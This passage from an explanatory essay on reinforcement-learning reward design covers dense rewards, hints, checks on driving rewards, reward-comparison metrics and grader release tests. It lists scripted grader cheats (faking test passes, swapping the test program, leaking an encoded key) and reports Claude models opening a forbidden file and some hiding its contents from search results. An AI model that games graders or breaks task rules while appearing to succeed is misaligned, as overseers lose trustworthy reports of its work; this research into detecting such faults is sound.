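A dense reward that takes fewer resources to produce might work better. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to rate attempts from 1 to 20, then average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. These averages usually differ even between wrong answers, so a group of only wrong answers can still provide a signal. In maths training with this reward, a model with 8 billion parameters needed about 10% fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

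The effect was larger for a robot arm in simulation. Adding a progress rating to the reward at every step let the arm reach the same success rate in 1.8 times fewer steps, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. But Kwok and colleagues count only training steps, not the verifier's computing, which could easily cancel a saving of 10%. The robot's saving is more likely to be worthwhile, especially if each step takes place on a real machine. Their formula rewards the level of progress rather than changes in it, so a robot could in principle keep collecting reward by staying close to completing the task, as with the flat bonus on the lock.

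### Help from outside the reward

When rewards are sparse, many training problems go unused because the model never solves them. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that a model with 4 billion parameters solved fewer than half the problems in a standard training set when given 32 attempts at each. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a smaller model failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems. Developers can try to make such problems learnable without changing the reward.

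The simplest way is to sample more answers. With p at 0.01, a model needs about 69 answers for an even chance of at least one success, and with p at 0.001 it needs about 693. Sampling more hides almost nothing from someone who reads the reward, but the compute needed rises quickly as p falls. It also doesn't always work. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes hard questions on which models barely improved even though some of their answers during training were right.

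A better starting model raises p on many questions at once. But the same reward can affect models very differently. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it when both were rewarded for giving incorrect answers.

Training with random numbers as rewards has changed models' maths scores in ways that nobody could have predicted by reading the reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, such training on a small set of maths questions improved a Qwen model's maths scores, but an OLMo model trained in a similar way on 100 maths questions fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school maths.

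Developers can also use demonstrations, but training a model to imitate them can make it perform worse. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to copy worked solutions lowered its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 51% to about 10%.

Qu and colleagues use demonstrations as hints instead. They give the model the opening of a human-written solution, just long enough for it to succeed at least once, and train it on equal numbers of problems with and without the hint. The reward is still 1 for a right answer. On problems that the original model had failed 128 times, the model trained this way solved 10% more than one given standard training, with 16 attempts per problem. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 48% to as much as 58%.

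In an example that Qu and colleagues examined, the trained model's unaided solution used ideas from the hint. A reader who sees only the reward would not know where those ideas came from. Hints can also make the training record misleading. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), giving a model complete solutions to hard problems raised its average reward from 0.091 to 0.790, but this increase is very little evidence of what the model could do alone.

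Finally, developers can choose which tasks the model sees and when. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites unsolved problems in easier formats, and the model also improves on the original versions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) provides a teacher's help on a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, so that groups of answers that had all failed contain both successes and failures. Simply adding easy problems is less effective. Qu and colleagues found that the model kept improving on the problems it could already solve and made less progress on the hard ones.

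With all of these methods, a reviewer can still read what counts as success, which is an advantage over adding guidance to the reward. But to predict how the trained model will behave, the reviewer also needs to know the starting model, the hints and the order of the questions. If the software picks questions during training, as in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the reviewer needs a log of its choices.

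### Long tasks

Skill at individual steps doesn't guarantee success on a long task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would complete only 0.5% of fifty-step tasks and 0.003% of hundred-step tasks. With fifty steps, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts would include both successes and failures.

Fu and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Suppose a task consists of n subproblems and the model solves each with probability p. Under a sparse reward, the ratio of learning signal to noise falls in proportion to p^(n/2) as n increases. With suitable partial credit, the ratio falls much more slowly or even grows.

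The experiments used artificial maths problems, where n is the number of steps from the given information to the answer. The dense reward splits each solution into four parts and credits each part for the new intermediate results it reaches. Another language model checks which results the solution has reached, using a list taken from a reference solution. The table shows success rates for a model with 1.7 billion parameters after equal amounts of training.

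| Steps | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 19.1% |

The dense reward was no better on short problems but far better on longer ones. This fits with Singh and colleagues' finding, since models could often solve the questions they used. Density alone was not enough, though. A different process reward, which scored whether each part of a solution was logically consistent, reached only 7.5% on the 16-step problems. A model can write many consistent steps without getting closer to the answer.

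Fu and colleagues also tried to keep the goal unchanged. Their reward gives a solution that reaches the answer full credit for every intermediate result, even if it took another route. The best policies are therefore the same as under the sparse reward, as long as some policy can always solve the problem. If no policy can always solve it, the reward may favour a cautious method that never finishes, as T1's per-check rewards can. Their reward isn't potential-based shaping, because an unsuccessful attempt keeps its partial credit at the end.

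In long agent tasks, a model may take dozens of actions before anyone can check the result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, reports that a reward given at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. A developer watching the reward may also be unable to tell whether training is working. According to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), hard questions often stay unsolved for many training steps and then suddenly become solvable, and the zero rewards before then don't show which questions are close to being solved.

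Researchers are trying to give agents more detailed feedback without relying on a judge's opinion of each step. *VICT* (2026) gives an action extra credit only if it has an observable link to some part of the final check. *TRCA* (2026) credits each step according to how the environment responds, so it can work before the agent has ever succeeded. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) learns which actions tend to lead to success, and reports success rates up to 4.1 percentage points higher across five agent benchmarks. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the gains on artificial problems.

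Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models succeed more often on the same tasks, so a sparse reward may be enough for some tasks where the small models needed help. But developers also give stronger models longer and harder tasks, where success becomes rare again.

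## What inspecting a reward can reveal

Somebody has to check that a reward, whether sparse or dense, rewards the right thing. A reviewer can calculate the reward for particular outcomes, compare the reward function with another one or with people's preferences, feed it altered inputs, or look for ways to score well without doing the task. These checks catch different faults, and a reward function can pass them all and still produce unexpected behaviour.

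### Eight checks on a written reward

Brad Knox and four colleagues set out eight checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Most require only a description of the reward and some arithmetic, not a trained agent.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how the agent acts, with no guarantee that they preserve the goal |
| Preference order | Two outcomes that the reward ranks differently from people |
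| Indifference point | A level of risk that the reward accepts and people would not |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that earns extra reward |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term in the reward |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | Terms or weights that somebody adjusted until an agent performed well |
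| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, ending conditions or time step |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, but failing one of the others is only a warning. For example, a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice, but it needs both penalties because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear.

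The preference check can be done by hand. In 2017, researchers published a reward with the CARLA driving simulator that gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for being entirely in the wrong lane. Suppose a car covers half of a one-kilometre route, reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the wrong lane and crashes. Its return without discounting is

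500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

A car that stays parked earns 0. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward fails. The formula's penalty for collision damage is far too small to discourage crashes, though someone who noticed it might have assumed otherwise.

A reward can rank these outcomes correctly and still accept too much risk. Another of the reviewed rewards, from 2018, is for crossing a road junction. It subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and gives 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying parked until time runs out and −10.1 for crashing halfway. To find the indifference point, they ask how likely success must be for driving to be worth exactly as much as staying parked:

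0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

Driving breaks even at p = 0.83, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once every 110 metres. Discounting each step by 0.99, as in the original training, raises that distance only to about 145 metres.

Designers may keep the crash penalty low because an agent early in training crashes so often that a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest putting the realistic penalty in the task reward, using shaping to soften it at first, and removing the shaping as the agent improves.

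### Driving rewards from 2017 to 2020

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on driving agents, ten of them in detail. They were confident that 13 of the 19 used shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

Eight of those 13 were among the ten that they examined closely. None of the eight described the shaping separately from the task reward or discussed whether it preserved the goal, and only two acknowledged using shaping. A reader therefore could not inspect only the task reward, as one can with potential-based shaping.

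Returns could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards. Seven of those gave a higher return for crashing halfway through the trip than for staying parked, though one was for a racing game, where crashes do no harm. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest allowed a crash about every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenager. Requiring the teenager's level of safety at the junction would take a crash penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

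The exact returns depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but reasonable changes to those assumptions wouldn't close the gaps. The survey covers research published between 2017 and 2020, so it can't show how people write driving rewards today. It is still good evidence that published rewards can have serious faults that a few lines of arithmetic would expose.

The checks also depend on the reviewer's imagination. The flat bonus of 0.1 on the lock fails the preference check when γ is 0.99, because looping earns more than opening the lock, but only a reviewer who thinks of looping will notice. Knox and colleagues give a subtler example, a reward equal to the share of the route that a car completes. A car that always stops halfway earns 0.5 on average, the same as a car that finishes half its trips and declines the others before setting off, though most passengers would much rather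 use the second car.

### How well people understand a reward

More than half of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, but writing a good reward may be harder than recognising one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested recognition more directly. Its 11 practitioners compared two rewards at a time for the Hungry-Thirsty grid and chose the one that better fitted a ranking of 12 recorded episodes, which they also saw on video. The researchers then checked which reward in each pair trained better agents.

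With only this information, the practitioners chose the better reward 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than guessing. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". The rewards were very short, depending only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. But three practitioners made no mistakes, so the task was possible.

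The practitioners did much better, choosing correctly 93% of the time, when they also saw a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. It measures how often a reward agrees with a person about which of two episodes is better. If there are no ties, and they agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

The reward described earlier ranks a car trip with a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked, which most people would not. Together with a safe arrival and a certain crash, this makes four options and six pairs. The reward orders five of the pairs as people do, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score shows that something is wrong, but not that the reward favours driving despite a 10% chance of a crash. Adding a plot of the two rankings, which shows where they differ, raised the success rate slightly, to 95%.

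Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if the episodes have the same starting conditions, so this method works just as well on a dense reward that nobody can read. But somebody has to rank the episodes first, and the score can't reveal a fault that doesn't occur in any of them.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. For 15 pairs of landings, all of them could see the return their weights gave each landing and which one an expert preferred. Six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

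The groups were tiny, and the published figures for the second group are consistent with one person's reward always working and the other four never working. The effort involved is more notable. People adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it, and many of the resulting rewards still failed. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained rewards automatically to maximise a smooth version of the score. A reviewer of such a reward would need fresh comparisons, since a high score on the ones used in training is weak evidence of its quality.

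### Comparing and simplifying rewards

A reviewer with two versions of a reward may want to know whether they differ in any way that matters. Comparing them number by number doesn't help, because potential-based shaping can change nearly every number without changing the best behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a distance, EPIC, that ignores such changes. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

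C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here, E is an average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. Suppose a designer adds 0.4 to the potential of the lock's fifth position. The reward for every step that leaves this position then falls by 0.4. The average reward for leaving it also falls by 0.4, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The first term in the brackets cancels the change for steps that arrive there.

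EPIC then takes a sample of steps and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and the maximum distance is 1. In a nine-cell grid, a sparse reward and a dense one had a distance of 0 even though they looked nothing alike. Two other rewards had a distance of 0.27 even though they favoured the same route when every move worked as intended. If the agent sometimes slipped, the best route under one of these two rewards took a small penalty to stay away from a much larger one. A reviewer who only watched agents that never slipped could have concluded that the two rewards were interchangeable.

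EPIC distances can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues wrote a maze reward that matched the true reward except near a spot behind a wall, where it was higher than at the real goal. They measured its distance from the true reward using three samples of steps.

| Source of the steps | Distance |
|---|---|
| An agent moving at random | 0.017 |
| An expert | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

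The random agent and the expert rarely reached the spot behind the wall, so their steps revealed almost nothing about the fault in the reward. Agents trained on that reward did very badly. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if the sample covers everything an agent might plausibly do. But broad coverage creates a problem for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates them on steps unlike those in their training data, where their outputs are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) develops a more general framework for such distances.

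All these distances require a second reward to compare with. If nobody has a trustworthy one, a reviewer can at best find that several learned rewards agree, but they may share the same mistake.

Jenner and Gleave's program needs only one reward. It searches through potentials for the equivalent reward that scores best on a simple measure of readability, such as small average size. They tested it on a grid where only the goal square gave a reward, and disguised that reward with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. The search recovered something close to the original each time.

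The most readable equivalent may not be what the designer wrote, though. On the lock with γ at 0.99, "1 for opening, 0 otherwise" is equivalent to "−0.01 for every press except the one that opens the lock". There are 20 possible presses, two at each position. Their rewards, ignoring signs, add up to 1 under the first rule and 0.19 under the second, so a search for small rewards would select the second. Both rules are easy to read and favour the same policies, but they give different impressions of what the designer wanted.

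Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons remained noisy after simplification. Because their method removed ordinary shaping cleanly, Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects real errors, which makes it a useful warning sign. They also caution that an agent may learn more easily from one equivalent reward than from another, so readers can't judge from the simplified version how well training on the original will go.

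### Auditing learned rewards

When a reward is a neural network, a reviewer can find out which parts of its input affect its output. Michaud and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence the reward. They then edited images by hand to test their guesses about what the network had learned.

In one small grid, the agent was supposed to receive a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The saliency map suggested that the reward network's output depended only on the image after the move, not on where the goal had been before. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. They confirmed this by deleting the goal from the image. The network then gave a reward close to 1, even though the agent had not reached the goal.

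In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display, and removing the display made its output much noisier. The reward learned for another game, Breakout, didn't rely on the display, because Breakout's score changes one step too late to be useful.

The audits could not show whether a fault mattered. Michaud and colleagues put a second goal in the grid, so that one goal was always visible, and the learned reward gave about 0 for reaching either. Agents trained on the learned reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, apparently because the learned reward was slightly below 0 everywhere else. In a world with an object that made all the goals disappear, the same fault could send an agent straight to that object. To judge whether a fault matters, a reviewer has to consider where the agent will work and preferably train one there.

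*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses explanations to choose between rewards that fit the same data. Suppose the driver in every recorded trip stops for people walking dogs, and no dog appears alone. A learned reward might favour stopping for pedestrians only, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All of these rewards fit the recordings equally well.

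In this method, a tester picks a familiar scene, such as a person with a dog, and the system reports how much each feature contributed to the reward. If the dog contributed little, the tester can guess that the car might not stop for a dog without a person, and rejects the explanation. The system then explains the scene using another reward that fits the data, the tester picks the better explanation, and the system updates its reward. This can expose a fault in a situation that the recordings never covered. But the tester has to know that dogs should matter, and the system has to treat them as a separate feature.

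### Documenting a reward

All these tools need access to the reward itself, which outside reviewers often lack. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document that developers would write and keep up to date. The document's six sections cover basic details, the system's purpose, the people and institutions it affects, implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

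Developers filling in the report explain how they chose and weighted the reward's terms. They list the measures they monitor but left out of the reward, and any known cases of reward hacking in similar systems. They also log every change and the reason for it. If the driving researchers had written such reports, readers would have known that the researchers set the weights by trial and error.

One of the example reports covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. The report raises questions that nobody could answer by reading the reward, however clear it was, such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead Meta to take it offline.

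According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, the long-term aim is to certify systems for use in particular fields, with regulators relying on the reports in their reviews. But a report can include only what its writers know and are willing to disclose. Before anyone at OpenAI noticed the goblins, an honest report on the Nerdy personality's reward would have described it as a reward for playful answers. Reports are therefore better at exposing careless design than at finding unexpected effects.

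### Trying to cheat the grader

A reward can be tested the way software developers test a program, by running it on cases where they know the right result. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a release test for the graders that score language-model agents. Before a grader is used, it must give a reward of 1 to honest solutions written in advance and 0 to scripted attempts to cheat.

Ghosh published three tasks with four honest solutions and 40 cheats. The cheats include claiming that tests passed without running them, replacing the testing program with one that always prints a pass, and leaking a password in encoded form. Most of the cheats complete the task properly but add one violation, so a score of 0 shows the grader caught that violation.

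Early versions of the graders had faults. One gave full reward to a script that stored a secret key backwards and reversed it when the program ran. Others gave 0 to honest work. Ghosh fixed each fault and added many of the new tricks to the list of cheats. A reviewer reading the requirement "keep the key secret" would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the code that checked whether the requirement was met.

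In one task, a model had to replace a leaked key without opening a file that held other services' secrets. Three of Anthropic's Claude models made eight attempts each and opened the forbidden file in 11 of the 24. Ten of those 11 attempts were otherwise correct, so a grader that looked only at the final result would have given them full reward. Ghosh's grader caught them because the operating system reported every opening of the file to a recorder that the models could not alter.

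The models usually searched the whole project for leftover copies of the leaked key, and this search opened every file, including the forbidden one. They did not seem to be looking for the secrets. Some hid the forbidden file's contents from the search results, apparently taking "don't open" to mean "don't show".

Ghosh's company sells licenses to more tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in the method's success. However, the paper describes one way to get full reward on a released task that arguably shouldn't earn it, and warns that a model trained against these graders might find loopholes that ordinary attempts don't. Release tests catch only the cheats that somebody has thought of, so, like the preference check, they depend on how good the people writing the list are.

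### Reading the reward and watching the agent

Much of the case for readable rewards rests on the assumption that they make behaviour predictable. One reason to expect this, given by Michaud and colleagues, is that a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. For example, a passenger on the way to the airport in an unfamiliar city can predict where the car will end up but not each turn.

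Specifying only the result works only if the model is competent and the user doesn't mind how it gets there. In Ghosh's task, the models usually reached the right result but often broke a rule along the way. All three had the same grader, but Claude Haiku opened the forbidden file in seven of its eight attempts, Sonnet in three and Opus in one. Ghosh then left the reward unchanged but added a paragraph to the instructions that repeated the rule and explained that it also covered searches. None of the 24 new attempts broke it.

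These models had not trained on the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how training would have changed them. In Booth and colleagues' experiments, which did cover training, the same reward could do very well with one algorithm and fail with another, and reading the reward would not have revealed that difference.

Watching an agent isn't enough to check its reward either. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks A first but C second. The agent correctly goes to A, so the error stays hidden until A becomes unavailable and the agent goes to C instead of B. If an agent does badly, a person who only watches it also can't tell whether the reward is wrong or the training failed.

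The table suggests where to start for different kinds of fault.

| Fault | Method most likely to find it | Why other methods may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty is far too small | Calculating returns for chosen outcomes | The rule has a term for the problem, so it looks complete |
| A learned reward relies on an accidental feature | Editing its inputs | Agents behave well while the feature is present |
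| The grader's code has a hole | Scripted cheats | The written requirement is correct |
| The reward ignores something important | Asking the people affected, or auditing results that earned full reward | Methods that start from the reward contain no trace of it |
| The reward is right but hard to learn from | Training several kinds of agent | Nothing in the reward is wrong |

The fourth fault is the hardest to find. In the digit experiment by Moya and colleagues, correcting the verifier's omissions required separate checks of accepted answers.

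When an agent does something unwelcome, a reviewer can combine both kinds of evidence using a test from Knox and colleagues. The reviewer edits the recorded episode just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then compares the two returns. If the original earns more, the reward encourages the behaviour and needs to change. In the ten attempts where opening the file was the only mistake, leaving it closed would have raised the reward from 0 to 1, so Ghosh's grader was not encouraging the behaviour. Under a grader that scored only the final result, both versions would have earned 1, so training would not have discouraged opening the file.
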